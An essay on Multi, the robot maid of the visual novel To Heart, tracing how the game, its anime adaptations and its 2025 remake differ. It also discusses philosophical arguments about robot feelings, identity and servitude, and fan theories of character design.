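# Multi in To Heart: the robot prototype with feelings and the copies sold without them

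## The story of Multi and how its versions differ

HMX-12 Multi is a robot character in *To Heart*, a Japanese visual novel that the studio Leaf released for Windows on 23 May 1997. A visual novel is a game told mostly through text over drawn scenes, with occasional choices that steer the plot. In *To Heart*, the player takes the part of Hiroyuki Fujita, a dry, unhurried high-school student, and each of the ten or so heroines has her own storyline, which players call a route. Multi is the only heroine who is not human. She is a prototype maid robot that the fictional company Kurusugawa Electronics has sent to Hiroyuki's school to learn how to behave among people. She has feelings and comes to love Hiroyuki, but the HM-12, the model that the company builds from her test data and sells, has no feelings.

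Tatsuya Takahashi, the game's main planner, wrote Multi's route and five others. The original was an adult game, and later versions removed the sexual scenes.

The player's route depends on how Hiroyuki spends his time. After school the player picks a place to go, and a picture of a heroine marks each place. Some scenes appear only after Hiroyuki has met a girl a certain number of times, and others only if she likes him enough. With most of the girls this mainly takes patience, but Multi's school test lasts eight days, so a player who wants her story has to spend those days on her.

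Takahashi had made two dark games, *Shizuku* and *Kizuato*, before *To Heart*, and he first planned the third as a dark fantasy too. He switched to romance to avoid making three gloomy works in a row. His collaborator Tōru Minazuki, who drew Multi, thought six heroines were too few for a romance, so they brought in another writer and another artist and expanded the cast. The team started on the plot only after creating the characters. In a May 2000 interview with the web magazine Tinamix, Takahashi said the story was there to "illustrate" the characters and that he had not set out to tell a story.

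If that is right, Multi's plot grew out of her character. One of the girls was to be a robot maid, and the memory reset, the sale and the missing function are things that could happen to a girl who is also a product. Takahashi also maintained that the game is set in the present day, despite its robots, and that it reflects the staff's own schooldays in the 1980s. The game contains very little futurism, and Multi is a classmate, though she belongs to a company.

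### Eight days, a promise and a disc

Multi is a maid robot who loves to clean but is bad at it, and at housework in general. She recharges through a cable that she keeps in her hand and plugs into a laptop. According to her character profile on the publisher's site for Aquaplus' 2025 remake, *ToHeart*, she also loves to please people and sometimes overheats and collapses when her emotions run high. As the makers describe her, then, her feelings affect the machine itself and not only how she behaves.

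Hiroyuki befriends Multi, and they go out together near the end of the test. On that outing she tells him that when the test is over, the company will reset her memory and reuse her data for the production model. This is standard for a prototype, not a punishment or a sign that she failed. Hiroyuki promises to buy one of the production robots when they go on sale.

He also meets Nagase, the engineer who designed her, and they talk about robots and hearts. Nagase's actions show his opinion most clearly. He gave feelings to a robot built to sweep floors, and after the company removes them from the product, he returns them to the one customer who will miss them. This doesn't show that he thinks every robot should have feelings, since the HM-12 still goes on sale as the company wants it and, as far as the plot shows, he privately restores the feelings for only one buyer.

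Hiroyuki keeps his promise and buys a robot that resembles Multi, but it lacks her emotional function, which Kurusugawa cut to save money. He then receives a letter from Nagase and a disc, which restores the Multi he knew at school.

It is unclear whether the robot delivered to Hiroyuki in this ending is an ordinary HM-12 or the prototype's own body. An archived encyclopedia article on Multi suggests that it is the prototype's body. The simpler reading is that he bought a production unit and the disc turns it into Multi. The plot gives some reason to prefer the article's version. If a disc can give any HM-12 feelings, then the hardware could always support them, and it is hard to see what the company saved by leaving them out. It might have saved on testing or support, but the story doesn't say so. If the body is the prototype's, it already had the parts that feelings require. This is only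 an inference from the logic of the story, though, and visual novels of the 1990s were not always careful about such technical details.

The PlayStation version, released on 25 March 1999, added new and rewritten scenes and a voice for Multi, performed by the actress Yui Horie. Takahashi considered it a new game presented as a port. Most later editions, on PC, PlayStation 2 and PlayStation Portable, are based on it.

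### The 1999 anime

Ukyō Takao's manga, which began in the magazine *Dengeki Daioh* five months after the game and ran until December 1999, is based on the game and keeps Hiroyuki as the central character. The television anime, which aired in thirteen episodes between April and June 1999, centers instead on Akari Kamigishi, Hiroyuki's childhood friend, who has loved him for years without telling him.

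Multi arrives in episode 10. In *To Heart DVD 3*, a review for Anime News Network, Santos writes that her new schoolmates consider her inferior because she lacks features they expect of a service robot, such as wireless internet. Hiroyuki and Akari warm to her anyway, and Hiroyuki teaches her to sweep.

Multi's rival, HMX-13 Serio, is a second Kurusugawa prototype, on trial at a different school. The drama CD *Piece of Heart*, released in October 1999, follows her there. Unlike Multi, she has a satellite link in her head and can use it to call on outside help. The company can choose between Serio, who does the work, and Multi, whom people grow fond of.

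Episode 11 turns that choice into a contest. According to Sinnott (2007), in *To Heart, Vol. 4*, the company will scrap Multi if she has not outperformed the other model. Anime News Network's *To Heart*, a listing for the same disc, also describes her as facing scrapping, with Hiroyuki and Akari trying to make a proper maid of her before her time runs out. Another summary of the episode gives a milder penalty, in which the company wipes her memory and installs new software. Both accounts depart from the game, where she is reset however well she does. In the anime she could in principle avoid the penalty by passing, so the two friends have to ask what passing should mean and whether a company that wants a skilled machine is measuring the right thing.

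Multi then leaves the school in the anime, though accounts disagree about this. Santos, in *To Heart DVD 4*, lists a farewell on a bus and a "graduation" scene, and refers to her "abrupt dismissal". Sinnott describes Hiroyuki struggling, after she leaves, with the fact that he misses a robot. The last two episodes are about Akari, her friend Shiho and a Christmas party, and Sinnott complains that the robot story "just sort of went no where", which would be a strange complaint if Multi had come back. The sequel confirms that she left, since it opens a year later with her still missing.

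The 1999 anime includes the parting but leaves out the purchase, so there is no HM-12 in Hiroyuki's home and no disc. Santos also mentions a "contemplative old man at the park", who is probably Nagase. If so, the anime kept the talk about robots and hearts but dropped the ending that resolves it.

The director, Naohito Takahashi (not to be confused with the game's writer), discussed the series in a 1999 interview, available in English as Animetics' *Takahashi Naohito/Chiba Yuriko on To Heart*. He did not mention Multi's story, but the rules he set for the whole series explain much of what became of it. The show was to follow Akari's viewpoint, with a guest character each week. Aquaplus, the game's publisher, first proposed Hiroyuki as the protagonist, but Takahashi's side said they would not make the show that way. Takahashi reasoned that a boy who solves every girl's problems and wins every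 girl's heart becomes a superman, and viewers lose interest in him.

In Multi's route in the game, Hiroyuki befriends her, she falls in love with him, and he gets her back by buying her. The anime leaves out the romance because Multi is as much Akari's friend as Hiroyuki's. Takahashi even decided against a kiss between Hiroyuki and Akari in the final scene, though he had planned one and Aquaplus had no objection. The game's ending would not have fit the anime's timeline either, because the series runs only from the end of the summer holidays to Christmas Eve, too short a time for a manufacturer to bring a new robot to market.

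Parts of Multi's character did fit Takahashi's plan. When asked what he could never have removed from *To Heart*, he named the girls' courage and the sense that they were doing their best. He described Aoi, a martial artist, as someone who tries as hard as she can and still cannot beat the older girl she admires. Multi is the same kind of character, a maid who loves cleaning but cannot do it and who is up against a better machine.

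### *Remember My Memories*

The second anime, *To Heart: Remember My Memories*, aired from October to December 2004 under a different director, Keitarō Motonaga. Hiroyuki and Akari are now in their last year of school. According to the plot summary in Anime News Network's *To Heart Remember my memories (manga)*, which also covers the anime, Multi reappears on campus without warning, "yet she is no longer the same Multi they have known."

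This time, Multi has lost her memories of the days she spent with Hiroyuki, and when he tries to bring them back, her mind rejects them. He keeps trying, and the attention he gives her nearly wrecks his relationship with Akari.

This reverses the situation in the game, where Hiroyuki's HM-12 arrives without feelings and the player wonders what remains of Multi in it. The Multi of 2004 plainly has feelings but has lost the past that attached them to anybody. The fourth episode shows how she responds to her situation. She and Serio are picking strawberries on an estate when the head gardener collapses from heat exhaustion. Serio calls an ambulance through her satellite link. Multi can only comfort the old man, and afterwards she wonders whether she is any use as a robot.

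This scene tests the two designs better than the school trial does, because both robots do something the gardener needs. If he could have only one of them with him, he would be wise to choose Serio. But Multi's part still has value, and only a robot with something like her emotional function could be troubled by the comparison afterwards.

There is less evidence for how the series ends. The fan wiki Tropedia describes an epilogue in which the friends have reached university and Akari has to get Hiroyuki out of bed for Multi's "reactivation". If that is accurate, someone had shut her down in the meantime, and the series ends as the game does, with Multi waking after a long absence. The series has a group of old friends waiting for her instead of the customer who paid for her in the game.

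### The HMX-17 robots and the 2025 remake

A disc also appears in the 2004 series. Sango Himeyuri, a schoolgirl who designs robots for Kurusugawa, gives it to Nagase, the man who gave Multi her feelings. Tropedia identifies its contents as the operating system of Ilfa, one of the later HMX-17 robots, so the scene connects Nagase to the next generation. The scene was surely meant partly as promotion, since Sango and Ilfa are characters from *To Heart 2*, which Leaf released on 28 December 2004, three days after the final episode aired.

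*To Heart 2* takes place two years after the first game. Judging by its robots, Kurusugawa's engineers seem not to have given up on robots with feelings, despite the sales department's decision about the HM-12. In an episode of the 2005 anime version, the developers let the robot Ilfa live with Sango and her twin sister Ruri as a servant. Ilfa makes dinner, and Ruri feels pushed out. The next day Ilfa asks the hero, Takaaki, how she can become Ruri's friend.

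Ilfa has the opposite problem from Multi, who was good company but a poor maid. Ilfa can do the job, but doing it hurts Ruri, who does not see making dinner as a neutral service that anyone may supply. A robot without feelings could have cooked the same meal and given the same offence, but it would have had no reason to ask for advice unless someone had programmed it to. This is the closest the series comes to a practical argument for robots with feelings, rather than a sentimental one: a servant that minds things itself is more likely to notice when the people in a household mind them.

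Aquaplus released a remake of the first game on Switch and PC in Japan on 26 June 2025. Gematsu's *ToHeart remake launches June 26 in Japan* (2025) reported event scenes in full 3D and a new cast, with Hina Yōmiya as Multi. Lawlor pointed out in *ToHeart remake releasing worldwide this June* that the remake was also the game's first official release in English. It came 28 years after the original. The anime had reached North America on DVD in 2007, and ADV Manga had licensed the first manga, but nobody had officially translated Multi's route in the game until the remake. Someone who knew Multi only from the 1999 television series had seen her leave on a bus but had not read her route.

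The remake very probably keeps the ending with the disc. Siliconera's *See ToHeart Remake Opening Movie Compared to PS1 Version* notes that Aquaplus modelled the new opening on the 1999 PlayStation edition, not the 1997 original. The option to switch between the new voices and the original ones is stronger evidence, because the original recordings only fit where the characters still speak the same lines. That leaves little room to change Multi's fate.

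The only announced addition to the remake that concerns the robots is a new story about Multi's rival, Serio, and Hiroyuki's friend Masashi Satō. Serio had no route in 1997. Gematsu's *ToHeart remake DLC 'Extra Stories'* (2025) announced the story in June, and Aquaplus released it on 3 July 2025, a week after the remake came out. It has no audio from the original cast because no such story existed for them to record in 1999.

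## What the production model lacks, and whether it matters morally

When Hiroyuki switches on his HM-12, he misses three things that had always come together in Multi: her feelings, her expression of them, and her memories of their days at school. Nagase's disc returns all three at once, so nobody has to distinguish them in the ending. The moral questions have to be considered separately for each, because wiping a robot's memory, taking away its means of expression and building one that never feels anything are different acts, and they may wrong different parties, or nobody.

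Feeling here means experience, such as what it is like to be sad. Emotional display is behaviour that looks like emotion, whether or not anyone feels it. Memory is the stored record of what happened. A robot can lack any one of these and still have the others, as the Multi of the 2004 anime lacks memory. Kurusugawa left the "emotional function" out of the HM-12, which could mean the feeling, the display or the machinery behind both.

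The most relevant philosophical arguments are about robot servants in general rather than Multi, so any application of them to her is an inference from the plot.

### Feeling and display

The game presents Multi as both having feelings and showing them. She visibly falls in love, and she overheats, which a maker would have no reason to build into a maid for appearances, though a programmer could script that as easily as a smile. Players believe in her feelings partly because the genre invites them to, and those who know its conventions don't ask for proof. Bruno, in *Artificial Intimacy*, a study of robot heroines in Japanese romance games, traces the robot maid as a stock character back to *To Heart* and describes the ability to develop feelings as a trope that marks her closeness to humanity.

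As the game presents it, the HM-12 has no feelings and shows none. Kurusugawa could instead have sold a robot that smiles when its owner comes home but feels nothing. It could also have accidentally sold a robot that feels but cannot show it. If the engineers had saved money by removing whatever turned emotion into tears and tone of voice, but left in whatever produced the emotion, that robot would sweep the floor just as impassively as one that felt nothing.

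The buyer of a production model could not tell from its behaviour whether it has feelings. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. A robot without feelings would show none, but so would a robot that has feelings and cannot express them. A blank face is equally likely in both cases, so if Hiroyuki starts out 95% sure that his HM-12 has no feelings, he will still be 95% sure after watching it for a year. Only knowledge of its design could change his estimate. Nagase has that knowledge, but he would also need to know which parts of a robot produce feelings. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) point out in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* that theories of consciousness range from the view that everything is slightly conscious to the view that only sophisticated humans are.

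At school Hiroyuki has the opposite problem, because Multi shows plenty of outward signs of emotion and he has to decide what, if anything, she feels. Santos was unimpressed by the farewell in the 1999 anime, likened Hiroyuki's attachment to what people feel for a favourite computer or phone, and complained of "faux A.I. philosophy". The comparison does show that Hiroyuki's grief is no evidence that Multi has feelings, since people also miss objects that feel nothing. But Multi, unlike a phone, gives him several other reasons to suspect that she does.

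The blog essay *the reverie of artificial intelligence* (2015) discusses two other service robots, Reverie of *Planetarian* and Isla of *Plastic Memories*. It argues that dismissing someone's emotions is cruel because it dismisses that person's existence. In Multi's case, this is a fair complaint against a company that treats her love as test data. The same complaint applies to the HM-12 only if it, too, is someone whose existence can be dismissed.

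In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose that designers should build AIs that draw from users the reactions that fit the AIs' real moral status, and should avoid building AIs whose status is unclear. An HM-12 with no feelings and a blank manner nearly meets these rules, but it resembles Multi and so draws from Hiroyuki a reaction meant for her. The robot with hidden feelings fails badly, because its owner would treat it like a vacuum cleaner without feeling guilty.

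The HM-12's status may be unclear. *Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) calls an AI's personhood debatable if one can reasonably think that it might be a person and also reasonably think that it might not. A blank face alone would hardly meet that standard, since dishwashers don't show feelings either. The HM-12 has a better case because its design comes from a robot that did feel, with a part removed that no customer could identify.

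Feeling includes more than emotion. *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), which bases moral status on having interests, stresses the distinction between consciousness and sentience. Usually, "conscious" means having experiences of any kind, and "sentient" means having pleasant or unpleasant ones. An HM-12 might consciously see the floor it sweeps without liking or disliking anything, and it is hard to say what interests it would have in that case. If Kurusugawa had removed joy and sorrow but left pain, it could truthfully say that it had taken out the emotions, but the robot would still have an obvious interest in not being hurt.

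### Who loses what, and when

The clearest complaint is Multi's at the moment of the reset. She has feelings, she loves Hiroyuki, and she knows that the reset will go ahead whatever she wants. The fact that she won't know of him afterwards, and so won't miss him, is a poor defence of the reset, because a person whose friend secretly betrays her is wronged even if she never finds out.

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building willing robot servants, but even he takes it as uncontroversially wrong to change an existing person's desires into servile ones that the person would have rejected. Multi's reset comes close to this, although Kurusugawa installs no new desires in her. Her love for a particular boy can hardly survive losing every memory of him, while her general wish to please people can, so the reset would leave her more purely a servant than before.

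An HM-12 that never feels has lost nothing, because it never had feelings to lose. That makes it different from a Multi whose feelings had been removed. If its makers had included the emotional function, some robot would have had a richer existence. But an HM-12 without that function cannot be worse off for lacking it, since nothing is better or worse for a robot that never feels.

The disc complicates this because Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that human-like moral status requires conscious experience, "or at least the potentiality" for it. If the robot in Hiroyuki's house is an ordinary production unit, the disc is all it needs to have feelings, and the same is presumably true of every HM-12 on the market. In a thin sense, then, they all have the potentiality. But an infant grows into a reasoning adult if people feed and look after it, whereas an HM-12 left to itself will never develop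 feelings. Its potential lies at least as much in the disc as in the machine. Schwitzgebel and Garza's condition is also only a necessary one, so meeting it doesn't by itself give the robot any rights.

When Hiroyuki loads the old data into an HM-12, he may harm whatever is already running in it. If the unit has no feelings, he has only reinstalled some software, but if it has hidden ones, he has ended or overwritten somebody to get Multi back. He has no way to find out which. The ending is therefore happy only if the company told the truth about its product. Hiroyuki faces a similar problem in the 2004 anime, where his claim to the old Multi doesn't settle what he may do to the new one, whose mind resists the old memories.

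### Whether the disc brings her back

In the first case, the body is the prototype's own, and the case for saying that Multi has returned is about as strong as it could be. The same machine has the same memories and character after a gap, much like a patient who has come out of a coma. She lost the time in between. The reset may still have been wrong, just as a theft is still wrong after the thief returns the goods, especially since no one had promised her that the data would ever come back. Even here, though, only the hardware was there throughout, because her memories left the body and were later restored from storage.

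If the body is new, that last connection is lost too. Someone who thinks a person is her memories and character will say that Multi is back, while someone who thinks the body matters will say that Multi ended at the reset and a new robot now remembers her life. Asking the robot won't help, because on either view she will remember the school and the promise and say that she is Multi.

Real owners don't agree about this either. *Astral Projector* (Kondo, 2017), an undergraduate thesis at Keio University, describes people who refuse to send a robot for repair because its hardware would change, even though its software would stay the same. Kondo's explanation is that people apply to robots an ethics suited to living creatures, whose souls and bodies can't be separated, and that a machine with a detachable soul fits this ethics poorly. This explains the reluctance but doesn't show that the owners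 are mistaken, since they may have cared about that particular body.

Suppose Nagase had posted one copy of the disc to Hiroyuki and another to a stranger across town, and both had loaded it into ordinary HM-12s. Each robot would wake up remembering the outing and loving Hiroyuki. They can't both be the one robot who went to school with him, because there are two of them and their lives differ from then on. Neither has a better claim than the other, so perhaps neither is Multi. But it would be odd if whether the robot in Hiroyuki's house is Multi depended on whether a parcel reached somebody else, since that changes nothing about her or her memories of him.

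If Multi's memories and character have survived in a new body, it seems better to say that there is no further fact about whether the robot is really her. Hiroyuki could reasonably be content with this, but the robot across town could not, because his buying an HM-12 does nothing to lessen her loss of him. It would also be wrong to delete her as a spare. Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the idea that an AI lacks full moral status because it can be duplicated, and the two Multis show why, since each would have her own feelings from then on, whichever of them kept the name.

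In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) recommends continuous off-site backups and mass-produced, interchangeable bodies, so that nobody need hesitate between saving a human and saving a robot from a burning building. This is sound advice for an HM-12, whose owner needs only a replacement that cleans as well. Hiroyuki could not apply it so easily to Multi. If he left her in the fire and loaded last night's backup into a new unit, he would be risking her life on the assumption that she can survive a change of body. She would also have gone through the fire, even though the backup would not remember it.

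### Whether anyone should build such a servant

Bryson's main concern is with the earlier stage of design. By "slaves" Bryson means servants that people own, as opposed to people that people own. Servants are useful so long as no one is dehumanised, and a robot can be a servant without being a person. Owners should have no obligations to their robots, and builders have a duty to ensure this. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) argues that people will own whatever they manufacture and nobody should own a moral subject, so nobody should manufacture one. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson adds that research cannot simply discover whether machines deserve moral standing, because societies construct both their machines and their ethics. Societies must therefore choose, and Bryson thinks they should choose not to build AI "we are obliged to".

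By this standard, the HM-12 is nearly the right product and Multi should never have been built. The HM-12 falls short because Bryson also wants robots not to look human where that can be avoided, and wants owners to have access to the underlying program. Nagase's gift turns a machine to which its owner owes nothing into somebody with an owner. In most readings of the game this is the kindest act in the story, but on Bryson's principles it may be the worst.

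The rule comes too late for Multi, who has already been built and is attending school. Builders also can't be sure they are following it unless they know that they have left feeling out. Bryson responds to a similar worry from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought it safer to attribute agency generously because trivialising a sentient being would be so harmful. Bryson replies that generosity also does harm, since it takes people's time and money away from one another and can let institutions use machines to escape responsibility. This is a good answer to an owner who dotes on an HM-12, which has no feelings, but it is weaker in Multi's case because, in the story, she feels the attention she receives.

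Petersen defends building not only empty machines but also "non-human persons who desire, by design" to do work that humans find unpleasant. He argues that slavery means forcing someone to work against their will, and that a robot that wants to do laundry works willingly. He compares this to throwing a stick for a retriever that loves to fetch, which does the dog no wrong. Petersen does not see why the game should become cruel if the dog were as clever as a person and still loved fetching.

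Most people recoil from doing the same to humans, and Petersen spends most of the paper on that objection. He concedes that a life of laundry looks poorer than one of friendship and philosophy. But he argues that creating a contented launderer is different from pushing an existing person into the poorer life, because the launderer would not exist without the design. He admits that this argument raises questions in population ethics, the study of which lives it is good to create, where every answer has ugly consequences.

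Multi fits Petersen's description well up to a point, but her makers gave her a love of cleaning that she keeps failing to satisfy, a problem his happy laundry robot doesn't have. His argument also doesn't cover what Kurusugawa does next. Petersen doubts that anyone can own a person. He suggests that a family might commission a robot, much as parents pay an obstetrician, and that the robot would be free to leave. Hiroyuki's purchase could count as a commission only if Multi could leave him.

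This theory is more favorable to the HM-12 than one might expect. Petersen suspects that serious moral consideration begins with the capacity to learn, because a learner compares how things are with how it wants them to be, and that this consideration increases by degrees from there. He doesn't mention emotion. A maid robot that learns where the cups go might have a small claim on its owner even if it has no feelings. Schwitzgebel and Garza would deny it human-like status unless it was conscious or could become so. Whether anyone can wrong the ordinary HM-12 depends largely on which view is right.

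Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to Petersen that the willing servant's autonomy is impaired because the servant's agreement counts for less if someone else arranged it in advance. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) describes the neo-republican view that a servant with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. Hiroyuki is a very kind owner, but he holds the disc and so could interfere with Multi. A legal right to leave, which Petersen's theory implies, would partly answer this objection, but the game shows no sign of one.

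In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen observes that robot fiction nearly always sets the fantasy of having servants against guilt about slavery, and that the guilt often appears as fear of an uprising. *To Heart* has no uprising, and relieves the guilt by giving most buyers a servant who feels nothing and one buyer a servant who loves him.

That love would worry Schwitzgebel and Garza. Among their examples is Robo-Jeeves, a butler who brings the tea, agrees with his owner's politics and would burn off his own legs to make his owner smile. He is as capable as a human and perfectly happy. They object that he lacks self-respect, because he ought to see that his life is worth as much as his owner's and his makers have made him unable to. His desires also depend one-sidedly on his owner's. If the owner changes his mind for no reason, Jeeves must change his too, and if the owner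 dies, Jeeves has to rebuild nearly everything he wants. They conclude that an AI with human-level moral status should be designed to appreciate its own value properly.

Unlike a Jeeves, Multi attaches herself to one person rather than to whoever is logged in as her owner. But after the gardener's collapse in the 2004 anime, she worries about whether she is useful. No one else at her school has to justify their existence by being useful. If her makers designed her to judge herself this way, they did what Schwitzgebel and Garza condemn, and her good nature makes it easier to miss.

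Petersen's obvious answer is that a being who is glad to exist has no complaint against the design that brought it into existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the makers for creating an equal and designing her not to think of herself as one. Their case doesn't rest on lost happiness, and they accept that nobody has a duty to create the happiest being possible. How persuasive their argument is depends on whether someone can be wronged by how they were made, even if they would otherwise never have lived. Petersen can also say that human beings didn't choose their basic desires either.

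They answer that last point with the example of a space probe that wants to die in the Sun. One version has the wish from its first moment. Another grows up, goes to school, meets other ways of living and arrives at the same wish. They think only the second really owns its choice, so they ask that any AI able to reflect on its values have time to explore them and perhaps change them. Multi's eight days in a high school are very short, but they give her the right kind of opportunity, and she comes to love someone. The reset then takes away the attachment that the company gave her the chance to form, and the company keeps only the data.

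Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that an AI free to reject its makers' values would be less useful and more dangerous, and that it might be wise never to build one, which brings them close to Bryson. Designers who want a servant whose values stay fixed should build an entirely different kind of thing, without pleasure, pain or conscious thought. The HM-12 looks like that kind of thing, but Kurusugawa made it by removing one function from Multi rather than by designing a machine without consciousness from the start. If Hiroyuki's unit is an ordinary one, a single disc was enough to restore that function.

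## Care as a product, and Multi as merchandise

### The cheapest worker

Kurusugawa left the emotional function out of the HM-12 for an ordinary commercial reason. The function costs money, and a maid can sweep and do laundry without it, so it is a waste if the customer is paying only for housework.

Karel Čapek gave a manufacturer the same reasoning in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot". Kodama, in *大量生産されるロボット* ("Mass-Produced Robots"), an essay that doesn't discuss Multi, argues that the play's novelty was mass production. Most artificial people in fiction are closer to handicrafts, each the single creation of an obsessed inventor. The play opens with a company president dictating a letter about an order for 15,000 robots, and the firm has 347,000 in its warehouse. Old Rossum, who started the work, had wanted to make a human being and so dethrone God. His nephew,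 young Rossum, shut the old man in his laboratory, discarded everything not directly useful for labour and invented the cheapest possible worker. Kodama thinks "cheap" matters more here than "worker".

Multi starts out as Nagase's handicraft, and Kurusugawa then treats her design much as young Rossum treated his uncle's. In the play, though, the robots gain feelings only after they are on sale, when Dr Gall alters several hundred of them to give them souls, at the wish of the president's wife, Helena. Like Gall, Nagase is an engineer who supplies, for somebody else's sake, what the business left out. Čapek's robots go on to exterminate humanity, although Busman, the company's commercial director, doubts that so few altered robots could have caused the revolt. Nagase's gift has no such consequences, perhaps because he sends it to only one person.

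Busman also tells the president that nobody at the company controls production, because the whole world wanted robots and the firm was swept along by demand. Kodama considers this the most important passage in the play. By the same reasoning, the blame for the HM-12 extends beyond Kurusugawa's accountants. If enough households had been willing to pay for a maid with feelings, the company would have had a reason to build one. Hiroyuki is the only customer in the story who misses those feelings, and for everyone else a cheaper maid may be a better buy.

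It is less clear that housework can be done without feelings. Kodama points out that a machine with one fixed task doesn't need to look human, but a household robot's duties change with the occasion. Its owner may say one thing and mean another, so it has to read faces as well as obey orders. People also dislike having their faces read by something that shows no expression of its own, particularly if it was mass-produced. Kodama offers Doraemon, a robot cat from manga, as a better model. He is tactless and sometimes makes his owner cry, but these failings make him more of a friend than his sister Dorami, who looks after people too perfectly. Multi and Serio differ in a similar way.

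This is a good argument for a maid that notices moods and shows some of its own. It doesn't establish that the maid must feel anything, and Kurusugawa could reply that Serio might learn to interpret a frown the same way she calls an ambulance. But the company would have to pay for that ability, and the blank HM-12 suggests that it didn't want to pay for expression either.

In *R.U.R.*, the robots spare one human being, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands. Helena's old nurse also works with her hands, but the robots don't count her work because it produces nothing they recognise as a product. Kurusugawa makes a milder version of this mistake if it values a maid by the chores she finishes and treats her companionship as an optional extra.

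### What Hiroyuki can buy

Hiroyuki's promise to buy a production robot is odd, because he wants the particular robot who went out with him near the end of the test. The company isn't selling that robot, only interchangeable units of a model.

In the anime, the company may sell Multi's personality itself. According to DVD Talk's review of *To Heart, Vol. 3*, the disc on which she first appears, the company will put her programming into countless maid robots if she passes her test. Hiroyuki could then buy a robot with Multi's personality, but so could anyone else, and each robot would presumably become fond of whoever took it home.

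Affection of that kind does not seem freely given. If a robot loves whoever buys it, it would have loved any other buyer just as much. Because customers would return a robot that stopped loving them, a manufacturer that advertises affection also has a strong reason to make it more dependable, which makes it less like a gift.

Hiroyuki pays for a maid, but Multi's love for him isn't part of the purchase. She came to love him at school, when he had paid nothing and had no claim on her, and she might not have if he had spent those eight days with someone else. The disc isn't part of the purchase either, since Nagase sends it of his own accord.

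A paid human carer who grows fond of a patient is in a similar position, because the wages pay for the carer's time and not for the fondness. But the carer can resign, whereas Multi would have nowhere else to go if her love faded, and some reason to hide the change. So her love was freely given when it began, but the purchase makes it harder for Hiroyuki to know whether it still is. He could find out only by giving her a real chance to leave, which most customers would not want to do with something they had just bought.

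The player is also a customer. In *Otaku*, the Japanese critic Azuma (2009) points out that each route of a visual novel presents its heroine as the hero's one true love, even though he has a different true love on every other route. Players know this and are still moved, as if the route in front of them were the only one. Multi might never have loved Hiroyuki, but a player who makes the right choices always receives her love as part of the game they bought.

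Bruno examines a harsher version of this bargain in a close reading of *Kikaijikake no Ibu* ("Clockwork Eve"), a 2006 game by the studio Ninetail. Its hero, Masaya, develops artificial intelligence for an electronics company and runs away with two female robots, Tierra and Fam, when his employer decides to use them as weapons. A rival firm takes them in and puts him to work on sex toys. The player manages the research and times each launch to suit the market. A successful product earns an erotic scene in which Masaya tests it with one or more of the heroines. During the story, the robots, extremely naive at first, develop into persons equal to humans.

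Bruno concludes that the robots and the player both end up in submissive positions. The robots become more human in whatever way suits the man who loves them. To get the relationship, the player has to follow the script and act by turns as warden, lover, substitute father and rescuer.

Bruno's findings about the player apply fairly well to *To Heart*. Players on Multi's route can't persuade Kurusugawa to cancel the reset, and they have to spend time with Multi during the eight days to win her affection. The findings about robots fit less well. Multi already has feelings when she arrives at school, so they aren't a reward for Hiroyuki's attention, and for most of the story it is the company that has power over her. A close reading also can't show how players interpret a game, even the one Bruno chose.

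The historical link between the two games is weak as well. Bruno relies on the Pixiv Encyclopedia, which fans write, to trace the robot maid to *To Heart*. Fans can say where they first met a type of character, but they are less reliable about who invented it. The company in *R.U.R.* was already selling female robots as maids because, its president explains, people were used to having women in such jobs. At most, *To Heart* began the type within Japanese romance games and the anime and manga around them.

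### A character in parts

Azuma thinks that after *Evangelion*, the 1995 television anime about teenagers who pilot giant fighting machines, Multi was "probably" the most influential character among male otaku (devoted fans of anime, manga and games). He offers no survey or sales figures for this ranking, and readers have to infer what he means from the theory around it.

According to that theory, fans in the 1990s cared less about a story's world or message than about its characters, and they treated each character as a set of separable traits. Azuma calls these traits moe elements, after the word for the affection they arouse. Examples include cat ears, maid costumes and certain ways of ending a sentence. TINAMI, a search engine launched in 1996, let fans search for illustrations by trait. Even a tuft of hair that stands up like an antenna could become a standard trait, and Azuma thinks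 *Kizuato*, the game Leaf made just before *To Heart*, popularised it.

When a character became popular, fans broke her down into elements, and artists built new characters out of those elements. Azuma's main example is Rei Ayanami of *Evangelion*, who is quiet, pale and blue-haired and has a mysterious power. Many similar girls followed. He argues that some of their creators weren't thinking of Rei, but that she had changed the stock of elements everyone was using. An extreme case is Di Gi Charat, a shop mascot created in 1998 with cat ears and a maid costume. She was given a story only after the design had caught on.

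Multi is easy to break down into separate traits, though Azuma doesn't do so. She has mechanical ears, works as a maid, often fails at her job, is eager to please and has feelings nobody expects her to have. Any of these traits can be reused in another character without the others. Bruno lists antennas in place of ears among the features by which players recognise a robot girl.

On this account, fans treated Multi roughly as Kurusugawa did, keeping the parts they could use again. Unlike the company, they kept the robot's capacity for feeling, which became one of the things that sold. Azuma goes further, arguing that when otaku call a game deep or say it can make them cry, they are mostly judging how well its elements combine. That seems too strong, because a player can recognise the formula in Multi's farewell and still be sad that she is going, and Azuma accepts that the emotion is real.

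Kacsuk, in *Using Fan-Compiled Metadata for Anime, Manga and Video Game Research*, tested one part of the theory. If artists increasingly build new characters from popular traits, new characters should resemble one another more over time. Kacsuk used two fan-compiled databases, one with over 79,000 characters from visual novels and one with over 100,000 from a range of media. Two characters counted as alike if they first appeared in the same year and had at least five recorded traits in common.

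Resemblance changed over time, but it varied with the number of characters fans had entered for each year and the number of traits they had recorded for them. Once Kacsuk accounted for both, the year explained nothing further.

The results were less clear when Kacsuk compared only characters with similarly detailed entries. Resemblance grew over time among characters with eight to thirteen recorded traits in the visual-novel database, but not among those with fourteen or more. Kacsuk expected copies of popular characters to have the fuller entries, since fans describe what they like. He therefore took the result as evidence against Azuma, but recommended further study. A more serious problem is that this comparison starts in 1998, a year after *To Heart*, and Kacsuk acknowledges that the change might already have happened by then. In a comment printed with the chapter, Shunsuke Mukae also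 asks whether an English-language database that includes games from outside Japan is a fair test of a claim about Japan.

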